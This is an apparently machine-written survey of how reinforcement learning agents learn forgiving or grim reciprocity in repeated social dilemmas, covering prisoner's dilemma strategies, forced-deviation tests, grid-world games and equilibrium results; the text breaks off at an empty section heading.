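# Forgiving and grim reciprocity in reinforcement learning agents playing social dilemmas

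## Repeated dilemmas, learning agents, and two ways to punish a defection

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all the players do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. In a shared fishery, for example, each boat earns more by catching more, but if every boat does this, the fish run out. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can cooperate only with those who cooperate with them, which biologists and game theorists call direct reciprocity. Its forms differ most in how players respond to a defection. Some players defect in return for a short while and then go back to cooperating, while others never cooperate with the offender again.

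In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Researchers have placed such agents in social dilemmas ranging from games with two buttons to simulated worlds with orchards and rivers, and some of the agents have learned to reciprocate. Whether they learn forgiving or grim reciprocity matters a great deal in practice, because one accidental defection is enough to end cooperation between two grim agents permanently.

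### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each earns R = 3 points, the reward. If both defect, each earns P = 1, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T = 5, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S = 0, the sucker's payoff. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect for this reason, each earns 1 point, when each could have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

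In the repeated game, the same two players play many rounds, and each can respond to the other's earlier moves. How much the future matters depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which an agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.95, endless mutual cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.95) = 60 points and endless mutual defection 20. At γ = 0.5, they are worth 6 and 2, so the two extra points from a single defection matter much more. In the laboratory, experimenters replace the discount factor with a fixed chance that the game continues after each round. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, note that the two are equivalent for risk-neutral players.

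A strategy specifies a move for every possible history of play. Histories grow without limit, and a finite algorithm cannot store them all, so much of the research deals with memory-one strategies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. Apart from its first move, such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one each after CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the co-player's.

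| Strategy | Rule | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Copy the co-player's last move | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | The same, but answer a defection with cooperation a share x of the time | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for ever | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperate if both made the same move, otherwise defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
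| Always defect | Defect regardless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these except "always defect" open with cooperation. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses the same notation and writes generous tit-for-tat as (1, x, 1, x) for any x above zero. Win-stay, lose-shift gets its name because a player repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Grim trigger needs to remember only the previous round. It keeps cooperating only if both players cooperated in that round, so its own first defection makes it defect in every later round.

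### One defection, followed for six rounds

Suppose two identical players have been cooperating until an experimenter makes player A defect once, in round 0, after which both follow their strategies. The table lists A's move first and B's second. For generous tit-for-tat, x is one third. Its row shows one possible course of play, but its points are averaged over all possible courses.

| Both players use | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Points in rounds 1–6 (A, B) |
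|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | 15, 15 |
| Grim trigger | DC | DD | DD | DD | DD | DD | DD | 6, 6 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | DC | DD | CC | CC | CC | CC | CC | 16, 16 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | DC | CD | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC | 16.2, 18 |

Without the interruption, each player would have earned 18 points over those six rounds.

Between two tit-for-tat players, the defection echoes. B punishes it in round 1, while A copies B's earlier cooperation and returns to C. In round 2 A punishes B's defection, and the two keep alternating, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. The grim players lock into mutual defection at once. The win-stay, lose-shift players also both defect in round 1, B because it has just earned 0 and switches, and A because it has just earned 5 and repeats its move. Each then earns 1, counts that as a loss, and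 switches back to cooperation. They recover quickly, but with these payoffs the punishment is too weak to deter defection. A's gain of 2 points in round 0 is cancelled by its loss of 2 in round 1, so any discounting leaves the defector slightly ahead.

Under generous tit-for-tat, the same echo starts, but the player whose turn it is to punish cooperates instead one time in three. The chance that the echo lasts all six rounds is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%.

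Deviations like A's also happen without an experimenter. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) assumes that players make the wrong move with a small probability ε, called an execution error. Two players using the memory-one version of grim trigger stop cooperating when either of them makes an error, which happens with a probability of about 2ε per round. They return to mutual cooperation only if both make an error in the same round, which has probability ε². At an error rate of 1%, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and takes about 10,000 to return. As errors become rarer, the share of cooperation between two such players approaches zero. It approaches one between two win-stay, lose-shift players, even though only one of the four cooperation probabilities that define each strategy is different.

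In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber distinguish leniency from forgiveness, though everyday language would call both forgiving. A lenient player does not punish the first defection, while a forgiving player may punish it but then returns to cooperation. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient. Tit-for-two-tats is both, because it waits for two defections in a row and then punishes only once. A variant of grim trigger also waits for two bad rounds but then defects for ever, so it is lenient but not forgiving. Ordinary grim trigger is neither. Generous tit-for-tat is harder to classify because chance decides whether it is lenient towards any particular defection.

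Errors also affect leniency and forgiveness differently. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and in the main treatments a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Where the payoffs supported cooperation, errors greatly increased leniency. People cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. Forgiveness increased much less. Once cooperation had broken down, people returned to it in 18–33% of rounds, compared with 6–28% without errors. Some writers use "forgiveness" more loosely. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) defines it as the probability of cooperating after a co-player's defection, which does not distinguish it from leniency.

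If two partners cooperate in every round, we can't tell from their record whether they are grim, forgiving or unconditionally kind, because neither has had to respond to a defection. Experimenters can add errors to games between people and wait for one to occur, but they can test trained agents more directly. In a forced-deviation test, they let the agents settle into cooperation, override one agent's move once, and record how long the others withhold cooperation. The table above works through this test in theory.

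It also shows a limit of the test. Tit-for-tat is forgiving by definition, and a tit-for-tat player would cooperate again after one round of punishment if its partner simply resumed cooperating, but two tit-for-tat players never recover. Recovery depends on both agents, so a single forced deviation may reveal little about how either would treat a different partner.

### How agents learn by reinforcement

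An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. After each action the environment returns a reward, and the agent adjusts the policy to increase the sum of discounted rewards. In a prisoner's dilemma, the observation might be the outcome of the last round, and the reward might be the points earned. In a simulated world, the observation is usually an image of the agent's surroundings.

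Q-learning does this by estimating a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s and behaving as well as possible afterwards. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the agent applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Take an agent with α = 0.15 and γ = 0.95 that believes defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 60 points. It tries this against a grim partner and earns 5. Suppose it already values what follows, endless mutual defection, at 20. The new evidence puts the value of defecting at 5 + 0.95 × 20 = 24, so the estimate falls by 15% of the gap, to 54.6. Several more such attempts will teach the agent to leave defection alone.

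An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out about the others, so designers add exploration, which means the agent acts at random with some small probability. Exploration usually declines during training. While it lasts, it works like execution error and produces defections that partners can learn to respond to.

A Q-learning agent that observes only the last round of a prisoner's dilemma needs a table of eight values, one for each of two actions in four situations. If it always chooses the action with the higher value, it plays one of sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, which include tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger. It cannot play generous tit-for-tat, which chooses at random only after the opponent defects, or tit-for-two-tats, which needs a longer memory. An agent's design can therefore rule out some kinds of leniency before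 training begins.

In larger worlds, a neural network called a deep Q-network can replace the table and estimate the same values from an image. In policy-gradient methods, the network instead outputs a probability for each action, and training shifts its parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. The deep Q-networks in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) act only on the current view, so they can respond to a past offence only if it has left a visible trace. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives its agents a recurrent network that carries information forward, so they could in principle keep punishing a defection for a whole episode (one complete play of the game).

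Most of these studies use independent learners. Each agent has its own policy, learns from its own experience, and treats its co-players as part of the environment. That environment changes as the co-players learn, but the agent does not reason about why. Most of the studies also use self-play, in which an agent meets only copies of itself or agents trained alongside it in the same way. An agent trained through self-play has seen only the defections that its training partners happened to commit.

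### What a forced deviation can show

The forced-deviation test for learning agents comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained competing Q-learning sellers to set prices, where a high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. The agents learned to charge more than competitive prices. When one was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the old level, which is a forgiving pattern. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes one period of punishment followed by a slow climb, and explicitly distinguishes this from a grim trigger. Deep Q-networks in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) also returned quickly to high prices after a forced deviation.

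Such agents may not have learned a rule of the form "punish, then forgive". Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, switched learning off, and forced one seller to undercut the other. 98% of pairs returned to their earlier prices, after 4.7 periods on average. But when they forced one seller to raise its price instead, the rival still cut its own price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same prices, so the sellers would have returned to them after any disturbance. When they matched sellers from different training runs, an index of collusion (0 at the competitive price, 1 at the monopoly price) fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

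Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single resting point is compatible with real reciprocity. Two win-stay, lose-shift players also return to mutual cooperation from all four possible outcomes, and their rule clearly includes a punishment. The calculation of what deviating earns is harder to dismiss. Against a partner's frozen policy, the standard test's one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best possible deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average. The partners' responses therefore did not make defection unprofitable, and the agents kept cooperating because they had never found the profitable deviation.

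A forced deviation therefore measures whether cooperation returns and how quickly. Further checks are needed to show that the interruption in cooperation was a punishment that would deter defection, such as forcing a deviation in the harmless direction, testing with an unfamiliar partner, or calculating the best response.

### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Defection is a single move in a matrix game, but in most real dilemmas it is a way of behaving over time. To capture this, Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas, which take place in a simulated world and apply the labels "cooperative" and "defecting" to whole policies. Their formal definition takes a set of policies of each kind, plays them against each other, and enters the long-run returns in a payoff table as R, P, S and T. The world is a sequential social dilemma if, from some starting state, R > P, R > S, 2R > T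 + S, and there is at least one motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S).

Deciding which policies count as cooperation and which as defection takes some judgment. In a game called Gathering, two players collect apples and can knock each other out with a beam. Leibo and colleagues measured defection by how often a player fired, with one threshold for cooperation and a higher one for defection. Policies in between counted as neither. A forced-deviation test is harder to run in such a game because there is no single move to override. The experimenter has to substitute a defecting policy for some period and decide how long that period should be.

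Three such games recur in the research on reciprocity. All take place on a grid of squares, and their details vary between studies.

Coins is the closest to the prisoner's dilemma. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which two players move about a 5 × 5 grid for 500 steps while coins in two colours appear, one colour for each player. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but picking up a coin of the other player's colour also makes that player lose 2. If both players reach coins equally quickly, the average payoffs for one coin of each colour form a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who take only their own colour get 1 each, and two who take everything average 0 each. When one takes everything and the other takes only its own colour, they average 1.5 and −0.5 respectively.

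Cleanup has an orchard and, some distance away, a river that steadily fills with waste. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and they stop growing above a certain level of waste. Players can clean the river, but this earns nothing and takes them away from the apples. Cleanup is therefore a public-goods problem, because faster apple growth benefits players who never clean as much as those who do. Defecting means not cleaning. Eccles and colleagues used groups of five, while the version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of test environments, has seven players.

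In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples. Under the rules that Agapiou and colleagues give, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one and zero with none. The average wait for an apple is therefore 40 steps with three or more nearby, 200 with two and 1,000 with one, and a patch picked bare never recovers. A player alone in the orchard has no reason to take the last apple of a patch until the episode is nearly over, but when others are present, one of them may take the apple that the player leaves. Harvest is a shared-resource problem because players defect by taking too much from a stock that others also need, whereas in Cleanup they defect by contributing too little.

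The difference affects how to interpret a breakdown of cooperation. Players can clean a neglected river again, but if a forced defector strips a patch in Harvest, the group's harvest stays low for the rest of the episode even if every other player keeps showing restraint. Total reward would then suggest grim punishment even though nobody had punished anyone. A better measure is whether the co-players still leave the last apples alone. Many versions of Cleanup and Harvest also let players fire a beam that fines or temporarily removes whoever it hits, so they can punish without ceasing to cooperate.

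A time step also covers less activity in these environments than in a matrix game. A common discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. Those 100 steps are 100 rounds of a matrix game, but in Cleanup they may cover one trip to the river and back.

### Grim policies and collapsed training runs

Studies of these games usually report a learning curve, which plots average reward or the amount of cooperation against training time. A low curve has at least two unrelated explanations.

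A grim policy starts every game by cooperating, but after a defection it stops cooperating for the rest of that game. A collapsed training run, by contrast, produces agents that defect from the first step, whatever the other players do. This is the strategy in the last row of the strategy table.

Suppose two grim agents play games of 100 rounds while exploration reverses 5% of their moves. On average, they play about ten rounds before an accidental defection makes them both start defecting, and they cooperate about 14% of the time over the whole game. Two agents that always defect would cooperate 5% of the time with the same exploration, so both pairs look like failures on a learning curve. But with exploration switched off, the grim pair cooperates in every round of a new game, while the other pair never cooperates.

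Ordinary self-interested agents usually fail to sustain cooperation. Hughes and colleagues cite several studies in which such agents did not learn to cooperate in social dilemmas unless researchers modified them in some way. In Harvest, Eccles and colleagues found that selfish agents did well early in training, when they were still inefficient. As they became more efficient, they exhausted the apples earlier in each episode, and the group's return fell. In Cleanup, the same team took a selfish agent that had learned to clean the river alongside agents built to reciprocate, then trained several copies of it together without those partners. Contributions dropped quickly. The decline happened over further training, as the copies learned that free-riding now brought more reward, so it is not evidence that any of them was retaliating for another's past defection.

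Even the direction of a curve can mislead if an experiment stops too early. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, a population whose members all learn at the same rate ends in unconditional defection, while one with varied rates ends in generous tit-for-tat. But the varied population also appears to be heading for collapse at first, because its faster learners become unforgiving and reciprocity declines even among the strategies that later help restore cooperation.

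A forced-deviation test needs learning switched off for the same reason. If the agents keep updating after the deviation, a lasting fall in cooperation could mean either that they follow a grim rule or that they learned to defect from the deviation. The test is also informative only if the agents were cooperating beforehand, because an agent that was already defecting has no cooperation to withdraw.

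## What game theory says about brief and lasting punishment

A punishment deters defection if the defector loses more from it than it gained by defecting. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects against a cooperating partner gains T − R = 2 points at once. Its later losses depend on how the partner responds, and the discount factor determines how much those losses count.

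### How patient a player must be

A grim partner defects in every later round. The defector can then do no better than defect too, which earns P instead of R, so it loses 2 points a round for ever. After discounting, this loss is 2γ/(1 − γ). It is at least as large as the gain of 2 if

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2.

A tit-for-tat partner punishes for one round only. If the defector goes straight back to cooperating, it earns S instead of R in that round and loses 3 points, one step after the gain. Tit-for-tat therefore also needs

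γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, the punishment takes away R − P = 2 points, the same number a player gains by defecting. It would deter defection only if γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P) = 1, but discount factors are below 1.

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) checks the thresholds for grim trigger and tit-for-tat by adding up what different plans earn. The table extends this check to win-stay, lose-shift. Each entry is a player's discounted total payoff from following a fixed plan against a partner who has been cooperating.

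| Partner | γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.56 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.6 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 6.90 |
| Grim trigger | 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 6.78 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 13.89 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.8 | 15 | 16.11 | 12.15 |

At γ = 0.6, tit-for-tat does not deter a player who alternates between defection and cooperation. That player earns 5 points in one round and 0 in the next, for a discounted total of 7.8125, compared with 7.5 for permanent cooperation. Comparing permanent cooperation only with permanent defection, which earns 6.5, would miss this. At γ = 0.8, alternating earns less than cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after mutual defection, so a partner who always defects earns 5 and 1 in turn. This averages 3 per round,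 the same as mutual cooperation, but is worth more after discounting because the 5 comes first.

Garrido-Merchán points out that if agents defect at a discount factor of γ = 0.4 and cooperate at γ = 0.6, the experiment may have measured only grim trigger's threshold of 1/2 and nothing about the learning algorithm.

Grim trigger deters defection over the widest range of discount factors, but most of this advantage comes from the first few rounds of punishment. Suppose both players defect for n rounds after any defection and then return to cooperation. The original defector loses 2 points in each round of punishment, so the rule deters defection if γ + γ² + … + γⁿ ≥ 1.

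| Rounds of mutual defection | Lowest discount factor that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.544 |
| 5 | 0.509 |
| For ever | 0.5 |

A three-round punishment deters almost any player whom a permanent one would deter. Most experiments on learning agents use discount factors well above 0.6, where two rounds are enough. At those values, the need for deterrence does not explain why an agent would punish for the rest of the game.

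### What errors do to each strategy

The thresholds assume that players never make mistakes. When two grim players each make mistakes 1% of the time, cooperation breaks down after about 50 rounds on average, as shown in the previous section.

Players with a high discount factor need permanent punishment the least and lose the most from it. At γ = 0.95, a grim pair gets about 73% of the extra value that unbroken cooperation would give it over permanent mutual defection, because the early rounds account for most of the discounted total. At γ = 0.99, it gets about 34%.

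Between two tit-for-tat players, one slip starts an echo, in which they take turns defecting, and the next slip ends it. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by mistake, the pair returns to mutual cooperation. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by mistake, both start defecting. These two slips are equally likely. A slip during mutual defection starts the echo again. In the long run, the pair spends half its time in the echo, a quarter in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. All four outcomes are then equally common, so each player averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round.

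This result does not depend on the error rate, because rarer errors make cooperation, the echo and mutual defection all last longer by the same factor. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically worsen tit-for-tat's performance, and that some unconditional generosity restores it without inviting exploitation.

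How much generosity is safe follows from the same comparison of gain and loss. Generous tit-for-tat answers a defection with cooperation a share x of the time, so it punishes with probability 1 − x. For a very patient player, one defection gains T − R and costs (1 − x)(R − S) on average. It does not pay if

x ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Permanent defection must also earn no more than mutual cooperation. Against this strategy it earns P + x(T − P) = 1 + 4x per round, which is no more than R = 3 if x ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2. Both conditions hold only if x is at most 1/3, the smaller of the two limits. The software library egttools also uses the minimum of the two limits for generous tit-for-tat. The strategy uses the highest safe rate of forgiveness because more forgiveness ends echoes sooner.

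A player with a discount factor γ below 1 gives the later punishment less weight, so its partner has to be less generous. The condition becomes γ(1 − x) × 3 ≥ 2. The limit on x is about 30% at γ = 0.95, about 17% at 0.8, and zero at 2/3, where the strategy is ordinary tit-for-tat.

The next table compares this drawback of generosity with its benefit. The long-run share of cooperation c between two such players satisfies c = cp + (1 − c)q, where p is the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated and q is the chance after the partner defected. With 1% errors and x = 1/3, p is 0.99 and q is about 0.337, which gives c ≈ 0.97.

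| Share of defections forgiven, x | Lowest discount factor that deters | Long-run cooperation with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 95% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 97% |

Forgiving one defection in ten brings most of the gain in cooperation and only slightly raises the patience players need to sustain it. Forgiving one in three instead of one in five adds two percentage points of cooperation, but it removes the deterrent against defecting for any player who discounts future payoffs at all.

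### Deterrence against recovery

Other forgiving strategies face the same trade-off, and some forgive too much to deter defection. Tit-for-two-tats ignores a single defection, so one slip never starts an echo. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as more forgiving than tit-for-tat under noise while still resistant to exploitation. It does resist a partner who always defects, but a partner who defects every other round never defects twice in a row, and so goes unpunished and averages 4 points a round. Tit-for-two-tats cannot deter this plan at any discount factor.

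Forgiver is a strategy that punishes once and then cooperates again, even if the other player has defected a second time. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues tested it in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), using a game where players take turns. A player who cooperates gives up c = 1, and the other player receives a benefit b. The researchers compared all 26 strategies that a machine with one or two internal states can carry out, in games of 100 rounds with a 5% error rate.

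At b = 3, two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each, compared with 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players and 28.1 for two grim players. But against an unconditional defector, Forgiver lost 36.1 points while the defector earned 148.4. Forgiver could still resist invasion because Forgivers earned more from each other than defectors earned from them.

Zagorsky and colleagues then simulated populations in which strategies spread if they earn more than average, from 10,000 random starting mixtures.

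| Benefit b | Ends in a Forgiver-led mixture | Ends in grim trigger | Ends in always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 52% | 15% |
| 3 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 4 | 90% | 7% | 2% |
| 5 | 93% | 3% | 1% |

The remaining runs ended in a mixture led by a variant of Forgiver that opens with defection.

The shift occurs because Forgiver cooperates with a permanent defector every other round, which gives the defector about b/2 per round. Two Forgivers earn about b − c each. When errors are very rare, Forgiver therefore holds out against defectors if b − c > b/2, or b > 2c. Zagorsky and colleagues derive the exact condition for a 5% error rate, which requires b/c to exceed about 2.28. At b = 2 the condition fails, and the cooperative mixture that survives contains tit-for-tat and grim players alongside Forgiver. Errors do not always favour forgiveness, since higher error rates in the same simulations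 could sharply reduce the chance that a population ended up cooperating at all.

Forgiver's success also depends on taking turns. After one mistaken defection in the alternating game, two Forgivers return to full cooperation within three rounds. If they moved simultaneously, the wronged player would punish while the other cooperated, the other would then punish that defection, and they would keep retaliating in turn like two tit-for-tat players. Win-stay, lose-shift, by contrast, corrects errors when moves are simultaneous but not when players alternate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* finds a similar difference among memory-one strategies. When players make errors, win-stay, lose-shift can be evolutionarily stable in the simultaneous game if cooperation is valuable enough and errors are rare, whereas every stable cooperative strategy in the alternating game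 has to randomise.

A designer can also choose the length of punishment directly. In *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021) designed a strategy called limited retaliation for games in which players get random opportunities to revise their actions before a deadline, and only the actions in place at the deadline determine the payoffs. Earlier strategies for these games were all versions of grim trigger. Under limited retaliation, both players follow a cooperative plan. If either deviates, both defect for a fixed fraction of the remaining time and then return to the plan.

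Hao and colleagues prove that no player gains by deviating if and only if, at every moment, the expected gain from deviating is no larger than the expected loss from retaliation. Players have less time to retaliate as the deadline approaches, so the plan must start fully cooperative and become steadily less cooperative. In their experiments on versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a market game, limited retaliation was significantly more robust than grim trigger.

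### Two learners that adapt in turn

So far the partner's strategy has been fixed. If both players learn, a strategy can last only if it is a best reply to itself, meaning that no other strategy earns more against it. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, asked which of the sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies are best replies to themselves. In their model, the players take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy. A strategy meets this condition only if it chooses the better action after all four outcomes of the last round, including those that never occur between two cooperators.

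Three strategies pass over a range of discount factors. "Always defect" passes at any γ. Grim trigger passes when γ exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), and win-stay, lose-shift passes when γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), which are the deterrence thresholds derived earlier. With the standard payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift fails, and grim trigger is the only cooperative strategy left. Usui and Ueda's simulations use T = 6, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, which puts the threshold at 2/3 for win-stay, lose-shift and 2/5 for grim trigger.

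Tit-for-tat fails because carrying out its punishment is a mistake against another tit-for-tat player. Suppose a learner has cooperated and its tit-for-tat partner has defected. The partner will now copy the learner's cooperation. If the learner retaliates, the two take turns defecting and the learner earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If it cooperates, it earns 3 in every round. Cooperating is worth more if the learner is patient enough that γ is above 2/3. Below 2/3, retaliating is worth more, but so is defecting after mutual cooperation, so tit-for-tat no longer deters defection.

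With the standard payoffs and γ above 2/3, two rational players who take turns learning reach permanent defection in three steps if one of them starts with tit-for-tat. The other player first learns to cooperate unconditionally, which is the best reply to tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat player then learns to defect every time, because that is the best reply to unconditional cooperation, and the other player learns to defect as well.

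The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the same weakness in terms of equilibrium. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best reply to the other as the game unfolds. They form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they remain best replies after every possible history. If the players are patient enough, a pair of tit-for-tat strategies is a Nash equilibrium but generally not a subgame-perfect one.

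Longer memory adds forgiving strategies that form a symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium. The 65,536 deterministic strategies that depend on the last two rounds are too many to check individually, so Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, derived a necessary condition for this equilibrium and worked out three examples.

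The most useful of these strategies is All-or-None, which cooperates only if the two players made the same move as each other in both of the last two rounds. After one defection, two All-or-None players both defect for two rounds and then cooperate again. Ueda's formula gives a threshold of 0.618 with the standard payoffs, the same value as for two rounds of punishment in the table above. At a 1% error rate, a pair would lose about two rounds of cooperation after every fifty.

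Delayed grim trigger looks only at the round before last and cooperates if both players cooperated in it. This amounts to two separate grim games, one in odd rounds and one in even rounds, so a single defection permanently ends cooperation in half of the rounds. It needs γ above √(1/2), or about 0.71. Delayed win-stay, lose-shift works the same way and, like the undelayed version, fails with the standard payoffs.

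In all the cooperative equilibria that these two papers identify, both players defect at the same time during the punishment. Neither gains by cooperating early, because that would earn 0 instead of 1. Tit-for-tat fails because it requires one player to punish while the other cooperates. A memory-two strategy that combines tit-for-tat with its opposite recovers well from errors but does not survive mutual learning. According to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, two players who use it restore cooperation in the third round after an error, without exposing themselves to exploitation. But it violates Ueda's necessary condition, so a learner facing it would find a better action in at least one situation.

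Ueda also proves that the best reply to a strategy with short memory needs no more memory than that strategy does, so grim trigger remains an equilibrium however much the agents can remember. Both papers deal mainly with deterministic strategies, which leaves out generous tit-for-tat.

### Why exploration against a grim partner misleads

The results above assume that each learner knows the true value of every action. A Q-learning agent has to estimate these values by trying the actions, and a grim partner gives it very few chances to do so. Once the learner defects, the partner never cooperates again, so the learner cannot return to mutual cooperation to try again.

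Usui and Ueda trained a Q-learning agent against a fixed grim partner. They used the payoffs 6, 4, 1 and 0, a learning rate of 0.2 and a 1% chance of a random action, with all value estimates starting at zero. The agent learned grim trigger at γ = 0.2, well below that strategy's threshold of 0.4. It should have learned to defect, because defecting after mutual cooperation is worth 6.25 points and cooperating is worth 5.25.

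The update rule from the previous section explains why. The first defection earns 6 points, and a learning rate of 0.2 moves the agent's estimate for defecting from 0 to 1.2. That estimate stays at 1.2 because the situation does not come up again. The agent updates its estimate for cooperating in every round of mutual cooperation, and this soon rises well above 1.2. The agent cooperates because it underestimated a profitable defection, but anyone who inspected the finished policy might conclude that the threat of permanent punishment had deterred it.

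The agent also learned grim trigger at γ = 0.9, where that policy was correct, but its estimates were still wrong. A correct policy is therefore not evidence that the agent has valued the punishment correctly.

Usui and Ueda tested this explanation by making the grim partner choose the wrong action 1% of the time. These errors occasionally coincided with a cooperative move by the learner and restarted cooperation, so the learner could try both actions repeatedly. It then learned to defect at γ = 0.2 and to play grim trigger at γ = 0.9, as the theory predicts. Restarting the game regularly should help in the same way, because a grim partner starts every new game by cooperating.

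A forgiving partner lets the agent try defection far more often, but the difference in value between cooperating and defecting can be much smaller. At γ = 0.9 with these payoffs, cooperating after mutual cooperation is worth 40 points against either partner. Defecting is worth 15 against grim trigger and 39.3 against win-stay, lose-shift, so the agent needs precise estimates to learn that cooperating with win-stay, lose-shift is better.

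### Many equilibria, and no way to choose between them

Equilibrium theory rules out some strategies but allows a great many others. The folk theorem states that if players are patient enough, almost any division of payoffs that gives each of them more than it could secure against a hostile partner can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the secure amount is 1 point a round. Garrido-Merchán gives two examples of possible outcomes, 3 points for each player, or 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. It is therefore almost uninformative to report that two agents have reached an equilibrium of this game.

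The payoffs do not distinguish forgiving agents from grim ones either. At γ = 0.9, grim trigger and All-or-None are both equilibria, and both earn 3 points a round as long as nobody makes a mistake. "Always defect" is also an equilibrium at this discount factor.

Which equilibrium a pair reaches depends on what the agents' policies can represent, where learning starts, and how fast the agents learn, none of which is part of the definition of equilibrium. An agent that cannot respond to the past can sustain only mutual defection, so Garrido-Merchán warns that comparing an agent with memory to one without contrasts two sets of possible strategies, not two learning rules. If two learners take turns finding exact best replies at γ = 0.9, starting from a grim strategy leads to lasting cooperation, while starting from tit-for-tat leads to lasting defection. The populations with uniform and varied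 learning rates in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* illustrate the effect of learning speed.

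## Mathematical models of learning populations

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, populations end up defecting if all agents learn at the same rate and playing generous tit-for-tat if learning rates vary. To find out why, James Wolfe and Joshua Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that adjust their strategies in thousands of small steps. Each agent has only two traits, so it is possible to trace why forgiveness disappears from the population and how it returns.

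### Two traits and one threshold

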